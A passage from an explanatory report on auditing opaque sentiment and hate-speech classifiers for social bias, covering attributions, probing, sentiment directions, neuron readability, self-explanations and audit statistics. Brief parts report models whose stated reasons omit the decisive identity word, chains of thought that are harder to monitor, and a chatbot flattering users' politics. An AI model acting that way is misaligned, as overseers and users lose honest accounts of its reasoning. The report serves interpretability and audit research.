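Next, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. For each text, the training minimised

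loss = difference in prediction − λ × difference in attention,

where a larger λ pushes the attention further from the original. Such models exist for both sentiment datasets. On IMDb, one had an F1 of 0.906 while its attention differed from the original by 0.405, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Large differences generally had some cost in how closely the predictions matched, and Jain and Wallace's method had greatly exaggerated how easy it was to change the weights. SST was the exception, because the attention there could change almost without limit at hardly any cost. Training the original model again with other random seeds, by contrast, produced similar attention on SST each time.

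One test reused a model's attention weights, held fixed, in a much simpler network that processes each word without context. If the weights identify useful words, they should help the simple network too.

| Source of the weights | F1 on SST | F1 on IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to have different attention | 0.592 | 0.700 |

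The original weights helped slightly on SST and more clearly on IMDb, so they contain information about which words matter for sentiment. The alternative weights did far worse than equal weights, even though the models that produced them predicted sentiment about as well as the original. This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's claim that trained attention isn't arbitrary, but it also means that a model can classify accurately while its attention gives high weight to unhelpful words, as Jain and Wallace warned. It is therefore reasonable to look at attention for hints about a dataset, but not to rely on it to explain why a model labelled a particular text negative.

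Neither side of the debate over whether attention explains predictions tested transformers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments and describes later work arguing that the value of attention depends heavily on the task. Transformers give more reason for caution, because by the last layer the vector at one word, such as "film", may contain much of the effect of another, such as "Afghanistan".

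### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Nobody has a list of the true contributions in a transformer, so researchers test attributions indirectly. In a deletion test, they remove the k words with the highest attributions and measure

drop = f(full text) − f(text without those k words).

Researchers compare the drop from removing the k highest-scoring words with the drop from removing k random words. If the attributions are faithful, removing the highest-scoring words should cause a much larger drop.

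A deletion test favours methods that measure the effect of deletion. In the "not bad" example, deleting only "bad" lowers the score by 0.3, which would count against the word's Shapley value of −0.05, even though that value is correct by the Shapley definition. With k = 1, the test doesn't show that the methods disagree about "bad", because they all rank "not" first and so get the same drop, 0.6.

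Deleting words also leaves unnatural text. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may drop because the network has never processed anything like the altered input. No experimental test they could think of showed whether a strange result came from the altered data, a badly behaved model or a bad attribution method, so they argued from mathematical properties instead. Those properties rule out some bad methods, but they can't show that the scores are useful for a particular purpose, such as finding bias.

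Researchers can test an attribution method by planting a cue in the training data, so that they know part of the correct explanation. They could add an invented word such as "zelvor" to every positive training text and to no negative ones, then train a classifier. To confirm that the model relies on the word, they add it to negative reviews that the model labels correctly without it. If the labels change to positive, the word caused the change, and a faithful method should give it a large attribution in those reviews.

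Passing this test is necessary but not very demanding. The planted cue is a single word with a strong effect, whereas a social bias may involve many words with weak effects. The classifier with the planted cue is also a different model from the one the researcher wants to explain.

### Agreement between methods and with people

*Order in the Court* (2021) found low agreement between explanation methods, especially on a transformer, so two auditors could examine the same prediction with different software and report different words as important. Agreement alone can't show whether the methods are right, because methods that answer different questions should sometimes differ, and two methods can agree because they share a weakness, such as the use of unnatural inputs.

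In *SAINT*, Yimam, Belay and colleagues compared attributions with human judgement in Amharic, English, German and Hausa. They collected about 1,500 to 1,900 texts per language, mostly social media posts and comments. One trained annotator for each language labelled the overall sentiment and marked the words that expressed it. The researchers fine-tuned six transformer models and calculated integrated gradients for each word. They treated words with attributions above zero as positive and those below zero as negative. They also prompted models to mark the sentiment words directly. The table shows F1 against the human markings, out of 100.

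| Language | Integrated gradients, range over six models | GPT-4.1-mini with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 8.2–23.3 | 43.9 |
| German | 10.0–23.5 | 42.5 |
| English | 6.1–13.2 | 35.2 |
| Hausa | 10.7–16.6 | 37.1 |

The attributions matched people's annotations poorly in every language. Some of the mismatch comes from how the two were compared. With a threshold of zero, even a tiny attribution makes a word count as positive or negative. Annotators marked whole phrases with one sentiment, while integrated gradients can give the words in a phrase opposite signs, as they do for "not bad". Yimam and colleagues add that the classifiers had little training data and often got the overall sentiment wrong, in which case the attributions explain a wrong prediction.

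GPT-4.1-mini was marking words that express sentiment, which is a different task from reporting what caused its label. Its higher scores therefore don't show that it explains its own predictions better.

The Amharic results are a good reason not to judge a model's attributions by how closely they match people's. The best match, 23.3, came from a BERT model pretrained on German, whose F1 for classifying Amharic posts was only 67.8. AfroXLMR-Social, a model adapted to African languages, had a lower match, 19.3, but an F1 of about 90. Three training runs with BERT models scored exactly 67.81 on Amharic, which suggests that these models gave every post the same label. If so, the model whose attributions best matched people's had learned almost nothing about Amharic sentiment.

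A faithful explanation of a biased classifier's prediction should differ from the one a person would give. No annotator would mark "Afghanistan" as a negative word in "This film was filmed in Afghanistan". If that word lowered the model's score, an attribution that left it out would match the annotator's judgment and hide the bias.

### Attributions as a test for social bias

Attributions can reveal cues that nobody thought to look for, whereas a swap test can find a cue only if someone already suspects the word. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", from the message headers, which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a model for classifying questions treated the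 name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

There is little evidence that scoring words helps find social bias in sentiment classifiers. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, searched a large archive of language-processing research and found only a handful of papers that used explanation methods to investigate bias. All but one merely illustrated the methods on a few examples. The exception added up BERT's attention scores over many texts to find words associated with political bias. The paper lists seven studies, including work from outside the search. Six concern hate speech or other abusive language, and the only one on sentiment replaces names in the text, much like a swap test.

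They identify several reasons for the slow progress. Most methods explain one prediction at a time, so the user has to choose which texts to examine and therefore needs some idea of the bias in advance. Even a clear result for one text doesn't show how many others have the same problem, which a swap test over many sentences measures directly.

An attribution can also understate the effect of an identity word. Suppose the film classifier gives these positive scores. The figures in the last row are published, and the others are invented.

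| Text | With Afghanistan | With France |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "This film was filmed in" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Country alone | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Full sentence | 0.08 | 0.89 |

If we treat the country as one player and the rest of the sentence as the other, the Shapley value of the country is −0.31 for Afghanistan and +0.22 for France. The value of the rest is −0.11 in the first sentence and +0.17 in the second. The sentences differ only in the country, so the country causes the whole gap of 0.81 between their scores. But 0.28 of that gap, about a third, is attributed to words that didn't change, so a reader who looked only at the country's value would underestimate the bias.

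Indirect bias is harder to find because the text may contain no identity word. A classifier could give "We prayed at the mosque and then had dinner" a lower score, with small negative attributions spread over several words and none standing out. Attention can also carry information from "mosque" to the last layer through another word's position, so the word may have affected the score even if a heatmap doesn't highlight it.

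People may also fail to recognise a bias even when the explanation shows it. Balkır and colleagues give the example of a hate speech classifier that wrongly flags reclaimed slurs. The explanation would highlight the slur, which looks like a good reason to flag the text to anyone who doesn't know how members of the group use the word. They also warn that developers can manipulate explanations to make a biased model appear unbiased.

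Some forms of bias don't depend on particular words. If a classifier makes more errors on one dialect than on another, highlighting words in a single text won't reveal it. Balkır and colleagues connect this to two ideas of fairness. Most bias measures compare outcomes between groups, whereas explanations are supposed to show whether the process was fair. In practice, users tend to check only whether the model relied on words such as "she" or "Muslim", but a model that ignores those words can still treat groups unequally.

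Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether fairer models also have explanations that look more reasonable to people. They fine-tuned models on biographies with information on gender and on court cases with information on nationality. Some training methods aimed to reduce bias, and others to make the models select the same supporting passages as people. They found that fairness and the quality of the explanations were unrelated. Neither task was sentiment classification, but the result gives auditors no reason to assume that a classifier with convincing explanations is fair.

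## Looking inside the network and asking the model for reasons

Scoring the input words does not show what the network computes between the input and the label. Researchers who have a copy of the model can examine the vectors it computes at those intermediate steps. With a prompted model, they can also ask for the reasons behind a label, which requires only the ability to send it a prompt.

### Probing and the sentiment neuron

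A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a network's internal vectors. To probe for sentiment, a researcher runs labelled texts through the network, saves the vectors from one layer and trains a linear model to predict the labels from them. The network doesn't change. If the probe is accurate on new texts, the layer contains information about sentiment that a weighted sum can extract. But the network may not use this information. For example, a probe might predict the length of a review from the same vectors, even if length has no effect on the network's sentiment prediction.

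The best-known early result came from a recurrent network, not a transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without any sentiment labels. When they fitted linear models to its 4,096 units, they found one that tracked sentiment. Applying a cut-off to that unit alone, they classified 92.30% of 25,000 IMDb test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all the units.

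Radford and colleagues also showed that the unit affected the network's output. When they held it at its positive extreme, the network generated reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" At the negative extreme it generated complaints, although some contained positive sentences. The network did less well on other kinds of text. Even when trained on 598,000 labelled Yelp reviews of businesses, a classifier using all the network's units was slightly less accurate than a linear model that counted short word sequences.

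### A sentiment direction in transformers

A transformer may spread sentiment over many units, but a weighted sum of their activations can still recover it. Researchers call such a set of weights a direction. If a is the vector of activations at one word and u is a direction of length 1, the word's sentiment value is the dot product a · u. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for such a direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models that predict the next word.

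One of their methods subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average vector for positive ones. In an invented example with vectors of only two numbers, the averages are (2, 5) for positive and (−2, 2) for negative, so the difference is (4, 3). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives u = (0.8, 0.6). A word with the vector (3, 1) then has a sentiment value of 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0.

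The researchers tried five methods of finding the sentiment direction, including a probe and a clustering method that used no labels. In the first layer of the small GPT-2, the five resulting directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, so the result doesn't depend on one method. However, all five methods used adjectives from the same film-review template, so their agreement doesn't prove that the direction covers every kind of sentiment.

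The sentiment value also responds to negation. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the values at "fail" and "doubt" are negative in the first layers and positive in later ones. The value at the negated word flipped in 78% to 100% of the 27 examples, depending on the method. A model needs this kind of processing to interpret "not bad" correctly, and a researcher can follow it from layer to layer.

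### What happens when the direction is removed

To find out whether a model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues removed it while the model was running. In its simplest form, this replaces each vector a with

a − (a · u)u.

In the earlier example, the calculation subtracts 3.0 × (0.8, 0.6) from (3, 1) and leaves (0.6, −0.8). The new sentiment value is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the part of the vector at right angles to u stays the same.

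One experiment tested a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It used only sentences that contained a comma and that the model had labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

| Change to the vectors | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Remove random directions at every token | Over 99% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 62% |
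| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 82% |
| Replace every comma's vector with the average comma vector | 81% |

Guessing between two labels would give 50% accuracy. Removing the sentiment direction at every token therefore eliminated 38 of the model's 50 percentage points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the drop wasn't merely the result of altering the vectors.

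Commas express no sentiment, but their vectors can hold a summary of the phrase before them, much as the vector for BERT's opening marker does for a whole text. Removing only the sentiment direction from the comma vectors harmed classification almost as much as replacing the vectors entirely, which suggests that this direction carried most of the information the commas contributed to the label. An attention heatmap that highlights a comma may therefore reflect real processing, even though it looks like a mistake.

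The direction doesn't explain everything, since 62% is still above chance. In another test, the researchers swapped the sentiment values of positive and negative phrases in a smaller Pythia model. This reversed the label in 53.5% of cases with the best direction and in 12% to 17% with directions from simpler methods. The best direction came from a method that adjusts it to maximize its effect on the output, which risks overfitting. The researchers suspect they missed part of the computation, or that other components compensated when they disabled one. They also suspect the direction combines several more specific kinds of sentiment.

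Recent work on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models supports the idea that one direction is not enough to represent sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write 3,536 texts about everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad version in several tones and for several audiences. For each pair, they subtracted the bad version's vector from the good version's. The average differences had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 with a shared sentiment direction, but in a typical pair that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

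Both results can be true because differences specific to one text tend to cancel out in an average. But part of the remainder depended on tone and audience, so it was not just noise. When Du and colleagues added the tone components to Llama's vectors, the tone of its writing changed, and 98.7% of outputs kept the requested sentiment.

An auditor could use a sentiment direction to study the film example. The sentiment values at "France" and "Afghanistan" might start to differ in a particular layer. The auditor could then remove the direction at the country's position and run the model again to test whether that difference contributed to the gap in scores. If the gap remained, the bias could still lie in a part of the vectors that the shared direction doesn't cover.

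### Sentiment in the layers of a fine-tuned classifier

GPT-2 and Pythia are general language models, so their internal vectors may not be organised like those of a fine-tuned classifier. Xue, Zhang and colleagues examined a RoBERTa model that had learned to classify tweets with 89.3% accuracy in *Understanding the Hidden State of Language Models* (2024). They sorted the vectors from each layer into two clusters without using the labels, then checked how well the clusters matched positive and negative tweets.

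In layers 1 to 9, the clusters matched the labels only 50% to 57% of the time, little better than chance. The match rose to 79% to 82% in layer 12, the last. Results for layers 10 and 11 varied with the length of the tweets and the clustering method. Xue and colleagues also clustered the output of the twelve attention heads, the parallel attention calculations, in layer 11. With the most common clustering method, the clusters from nine heads matched the labels of short tweets 77% to 80% of the time, but those from the other three matched only 50% to 54% of the time. The researchers inferred that some heads are redundant.

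That inference is weak because the experiment didn't test whether switching off the three heads changed the labels. The low scores in early layers also don't prove that sentiment is absent there. Clustering finds the largest differences between texts, which could be in topic or length, while a probe trained on labels could pick out a smaller difference in sentiment. The experiment does suggest that sentiment becomes the main difference between tweets only in the last few layers.

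### How readable single neurons are

After Radford and colleagues found their sentiment neuron, many researchers came to doubt that single neurons in language models were worth interpreting. Shone and Dunlap (2026) list three reasons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*: one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs, the representation of a concept can change between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore turned to directions in activation space and to additional models trained to separate the concepts mixed together in neurons.

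Two groups challenged this view in late 2026. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. This estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI classed about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

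Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, studied what activates each neuron in a model and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to a question about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, because the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

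Even if most neurons are readable, a prediction may depend on too many of them for a person to check. Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that neurons are sparse, meaning only a few matter for any one token. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai tested this on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each must keep for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

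Reading neurons can still help with an audit that doesn't require a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In principle, a developer could compare a sentiment classifier with its pretrained model in the same way. But the hidden behaviours in the test cases were trained deliberately, and may be easier to find than an unintended social bias. The neurons were also usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

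### Translating internal activity into text

Some of the largest research teams no longer aim mainly for a complete explanation of a model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team made a similar announcement a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

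*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made of two copies of the model under study. One turns an internal vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to preserve information about the vector.

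The most relevant result for an audit of social bias is that the descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the model has inferred it from context. A description might show that a classifier associates "We prayed at the mosque and then had dinner" with Muslims, even though the sentence doesn't name them. This would not prove that the association lowered the score.

The descriptions may also be wrong. Training rewards descriptions from which the vector can be rebuilt accurately, whether or not they are true, so a false detail could remain if it hardly affects the rebuilt vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

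### Asking the model for its reasons

A prompted model can explain a label in ordinary language, but it generates the explanation as it does any other text, by predicting likely words. The explanation therefore may not describe the calculation that produced the label. It can influence the label only if the model writes it first, because the model then processes those words when it chooses the label. Even then, the explanation may leave out other influences.

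Researchers can use a swap test to check a model's stated reasons. They ask for a label and a reason, change one cue in the text, and ask again. If the label changes consistently over repeated runs, the cue affected it, and a faithful reason should mention that cue. Suppose a model labels the film sentence neutral with France and negative with Afghanistan. If it explains the negative label by calling the sentence dull, it has left out the word that changed the label. A reason is also unfaithful if it cites the country when changing the country has no effect.

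An early experiment on sentiment shows how hard it can be to measure faithfulness. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had ChatGPT label 100 sentences from film reviews and score each word's importance from −1 to 1. ChatGPT was 92% accurate when it gave only a label, 88% when it explained the label afterwards and 85% when it explained first. These differences amount to only a few sentences, but there is no sign that explaining improved the labels.

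The researchers compared ChatGPT's ratings of each word's importance with those from LIME and from deleting one word at a time. When ChatGPT explained its labels afterwards, removing the words it rated highest lowered its confidence by an average of 0.27. The average drop was also 0.27 for LIME's highest-rated words, and 0.20 for those from single-word deletion. Despite these similar results, the three methods differed greatly in which words they rated as important.

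The scores may be similar only because the test couldn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Huang and colleagues couldn't see the model's token probabilities, so they asked it to state its confidence as a number. The model usually chose round numbers and often repeated them after a word was removed. It gave "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" a 0.90, and the score was still 0.80 when little more than "One of the movies" remained. When the model wrote its explanation first, removing a single word left its stated confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words.

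ChatGPT also tended to copy importance values from solved examples. If "the" had a value of 0.163 in an example, the model was likely to give it the same value in a new sentence. This is good evidence that the model was at least partly imitating the format of an explanation rather than reporting how each word affected its label.

It is more useful to ask the model for a counterfactual, a changed version of the text that would receive a different label. The user can then give the model the new version and check whether the label changes. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) compared this approach, in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, with asking them to quote the important parts of a text. The quoted parts agreed well with human judgement but didn't necessarily show how the model had reached its decision. Counterfactuals could be highly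 faithful, but each one needed checking.

A counterfactual that passes the check may still not reveal a bias. If a model replaces "This film was filmed in Afghanistan" with "This film was wonderful", the label will probably become positive, but this does not show whether the country affected the original label. To test for country bias, the user would have to require the model to change only the country, which turns the request into an ordinary swap test.

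### Written reasoning in newer models

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Auditors can examine this text, but it may omit steps that affected the answer. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

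Neither finding comes from sentiment classification, but the concern probably applies there too. Labelling a short review is easy enough that a model doesn't need written steps. ChatGPT reached 92% accuracy without them in 2023. A researcher can test whether a chain of thought matters by editing it and checking whether the label changes. If the model still outputs "negative" after the researcher reverses the argument in its reasoning, that argument probably had little influence on the label.

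### Whether the reasons mention the identity word

In their hate speech experiment, Wang and Song also collected the models' reasons for their labels so they could compare the reasons for a missed statement about women with those for the same statement about other groups. They searched these reasons for wording that refers to a protected group, and for wording that treats the statement as personal or denies that it targets such a group.

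In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, it described the statement about women as personal or as not targeting a protected group, but cited protected status for at least one other group. DeepSeek did the same in 9 of 16 templates. For example, it wrote that the sentence "I have so much disdain for these women" does not include "a protected characteristic target". When "trans people" replaced "women", it labeled the sentence hate speech against a protected group.

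The models' reasons sometimes mentioned women or gender, but mentioning the identity word does not reveal that it changed the label. Hy4's reason for one missed statement was that it expressed dislike of a group of women but was not dehumanising or violent. Yet Hy4 labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech, although it was no more dehumanising or violent. A moderator who read only the reason for the statement about women would see a plausible standard and could not tell that the model applied it unequally.

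The reasons were more informative for statements about immigrants. With the definition of hate speech in its prompt, Hy4 missed 13 of these statements that it had previously detected, and its stated reason was that the definition didn't list immigrants. That reason matches the change the researchers had made to the prompt. But the same definition does list sex, and in 20 of the 27 templates that Hy4 still missed for women, its reasons showed the same contrast as before.

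## What an audit can and cannot establish about an opaque classifier

An audit is a systematic examination of a model, by its developer, a user or an outsider, to find out whether it treats groups differently and why. Transformers make the "why" difficult because they are opaque: nobody can readily state, in terms a person could check, what led to a particular output. Together, the weaknesses of swap tests and explanations suggest that nobody can properly audit such a classifier for social bias. The argument has three premises:

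1. An audit should establish whether a classifier treats groups differently, what causes the difference and how likely it is to recur in new texts.
2. Tests of the outputs detect only the differences they probe for.
3. Explanations of a transformer's predictions are not faithful enough to fill the gap.

Each of these premises is partly right, but they are too weak to show that an auditor can only report some differences between groups, and can neither explain them nor rule out others.

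### Which cause an audit needs to find

The cause of a score gap can be a word in the text, a computation inside the network or something in the training data. A swap test can identify the word, as it did with the country in the film sentences, but it doesn't show what the model had learned about Afghanistan or from which texts.

How much more an auditor needs to know depends on the purpose of the audit. A researcher who wants to compare news coverage of different countries can reject the DistilBERT classifier because of the gap alone. A developer who wants to repair the classifier also needs to know whether the labelled examples, the pretraining text or both caused the gap.

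Some people argue that an audit only needs to test outcomes, not explain them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly supports this view, arguing that auditors should at least be able to query the trained model because its answers are concrete evidence about the system. Such tests require little from the developer and work the same way for any type of model. They also suit AI systems unusually well, because an auditor can query a model as often as necessary, whereas a human complaints officer who has read a letter can't judge it afresh with a different name at the bottom.

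New York City's rules on automated hiring tools require a bias audit that compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75, and the auditor can calculate it without knowing how the tool works.

A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The 2018 competition entries whose gender gaps cancelled out on average are a mild example. A more detailed output test can uncover that kind of problem, so such a problem isn't a reason to demand an explanation in every audit.

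### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor runs n independent swap tests and no label changes. If swapping the identity word changes the label in a share p of all such texts, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n when n is large.

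The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Kiritchenko and Mohammad made 1,584 gender comparisons per system. If that many independent trials produced no label change, the true rate could still be 3/1,584, or about 0.19%.

| Independent trials without a label change | Highest rate still plausible | Texts per million |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24% | 238,000 |
| 144 | 2.1% | 20,600 |
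| 1,584 | 0.19% | 1,900 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A problem that affects one text in 1,000 would escape 1,584 trials about one time in five.

That limit assumes the comparisons are independent, but all 1,584 come from only eleven templates. If the classifier responded to a swap in the same way in every sentence built from a given template, there would in effect be eleven trials, and the limit would be 24%. The real figure lies between these two limits, and an auditor can lower it more effectively by adding new kinds of sentences than by adding names to the old ones.

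The limit also applies to the tested groups taken together, not to each group. If 1,584 trials were spread evenly over 190 countries, each country would get about eight. If none of a country's eight trials showed a change, a rate of change as high as 31% would still be plausible for that country.

Large samples are at least affordable. Testing three million pairs means classifying six million texts, which would cost about $200 with RoBERTa and $7,000 with Claude at the prices Valdes Gonzalez estimated for film reviews. Short sentences would cost less than reviews.

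However large the sample, an audit's results apply only to texts like those tested. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without additional assumptions. Random sampling provides one. An auditor can draw a random sample of the texts that mention a country from those the classifier actually processes, swap the country in each, and apply the resulting limit on how often labels change to the rest of that stream. A random sample therefore provides evidence about texts outside it, so the premise that tests detect only what they probe for is too strong. This evidence doesn't show whether the label of any particular text would change, and it no longer applies once the stream changes. If the auditor writes templates instead, the limit applies only to templates.

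A clean result can also mislead in other ways. If an audit compares only labels, a swap that lowers the positive probability from 0.89 to 0.51 counts as no change. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test cases can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The Equity Evaluation Corpus is public, so a developer could train a classifier to give equal scores on all 8,640 sentences. Auditors can guard against this by keeping some of their test sentences secret.

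### Using explanations that may be wrong

An auditor has good reason not to rely on explanations of a classifier's output without checking them. Different attribution methods give conflicting results, and prompted models often leave the decisive identity word out of their stated reasons. But an auditor can still use an explanation to decide what to test. If a method highlights "mosque" in a text with a surprisingly low score, the auditor can write several hundred pairs of sentences that differ only in using "mosque" or "church" and compare the scores. An unfaithful explanation then wastes the auditor's time but doesn't produce a false finding.

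It is harder to use explanations to show that a bias is absent than that it is present. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Examples of consistent answers are limited evidence that it doesn't. The evidence would be stronger if nobody could train a classifier to tell from the chatbot's internal vectors whether the user was conservative or liberal, because the chatbot can hardly adapt to something it hasn't represented.

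The same test could in principle show that a sentiment classifier has no country bias, but in practice it rarely would. Information about the country helps a pretrained model predict the other words in a sentence, so the model's internal vectors almost certainly encode the country, and a probe can't show whether the model uses that information. A probe may also be too simple to find information that the network can use.

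### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues use "black-box access" to describe auditors who can only send texts and read the answers. White-box access adds the weights and all the internal calculations, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. What they call "outside-the-box access" covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as the training data, documentation and internal test results. The table applies these distinctions to country bias. An auditor with the weights can also run the model, but training data and documentation alone don't provide any outputs.

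| Question | Outputs | Weights | Training data and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does changing the country change the score? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How often does it do so in a given kind of text? | Yes, from a sample | Yes, from a sample | No |
| Which sentences have the largest gaps? | By trial and error | By a guided search | Suggestions of what to test |
| Where in the network does the difference arise? | No | In part | No |
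| Which stage of training produced it? | No | Clues only | Yes, if the auditor can retrain the model |
| Did the developer know about it? | No | No | Yes, if the records are complete |

Some services return only a label, while others also return probabilities, which would let an auditor detect the drop from 0.89 to 0.51.

In the guided search, the auditor uses gradients to calculate which changes to a text would move the score most, and tries those instead of waiting for a random sample to contain a rare failure. Casper and colleagues report that such methods find failures more efficiently than searches based on outputs alone, although they work less smoothly on text than on images because words can't change by small amounts. Some of the inputs they produce are strings that no person would write. Such a search can prove that a large gap exists, but it doesn't measure how often users will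 encounter one.

Training data and documentation are most useful for tracing the cause of a bias. Casper and colleagues mention that an unrepresentative group of annotators can point to particular biases. For example, an outsider who learned that twenty psychology students had rated the Polish model's texts would know to check whether those ratings caused its bias on politicians' names.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that a demanding audit needs more than access to outputs, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit needs at least that much. These claims are compatible, despite the papers' different emphases. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* overstates its case when it claims that the results of output tests are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. They match only if the same version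 runs with the same settings on similar texts, and if nobody has adjusted it for the test.

### Secrecy and opacity

Some critics hold that secrecy is the main obstacle to auditing because developers withhold models and data that auditors could study, and this is largely true of commercial systems. Casper and colleagues observe that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it is plausible for a transformer's source code. DistilBERT's code is the same whatever its weights are and contains nothing about Afghanistan, for example. The claim doesn't hold for access to weights and training data.

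Developers also argue that wider access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Auditors in other fields have dealt with similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises, or use an interface that runs their analyses on the real weights without letting them copy anything. Such an interface is still difficult to design, because some of the information auditors want could help an outsider reconstruct the weights.

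The film classifier is hard to explain even though almost nothing about it is secret, so secrecy is only part of the problem. Anyone can download the weights and the SST-2 sentences, and Hugging Face lists the training settings. Yet reading the company's documentation and inspecting the network's internal numbers does not reveal the cause of the gap between France and Afghanistan.

Openness does make experiments possible. An auditor could delete every labelled example that names a country, fine-tune DistilBERT again and measure the gap. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that the auditor could repeat each version with several random seeds. If the gap remained, examples that name countries could not be its main source. The auditor could then fine-tune a different pretrained model in the same way. These experiments could identify which stage of training caused the gap without anyone having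 to interpret the network. Missing data hinders the search for this kind of cause more than opacity does.

### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining opaque models after the fact. She argues that no explanation of such a model can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would reproduce the model's behaviour and make the original unnecessary. For important decisions, she recommends that developers use models people can understand from the start.

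A linear word-count model is much easier to audit than a transformer. If each country is a single entry in the vocabulary, the auditor can subtract one country's weight from another's to find how much replacing one name with the other changes the score of any sentence. Testing a transformer can't provide that certainty, even if three million trials reveal no gap. The linear model's developer can also remove the gap by giving both names the same weight.

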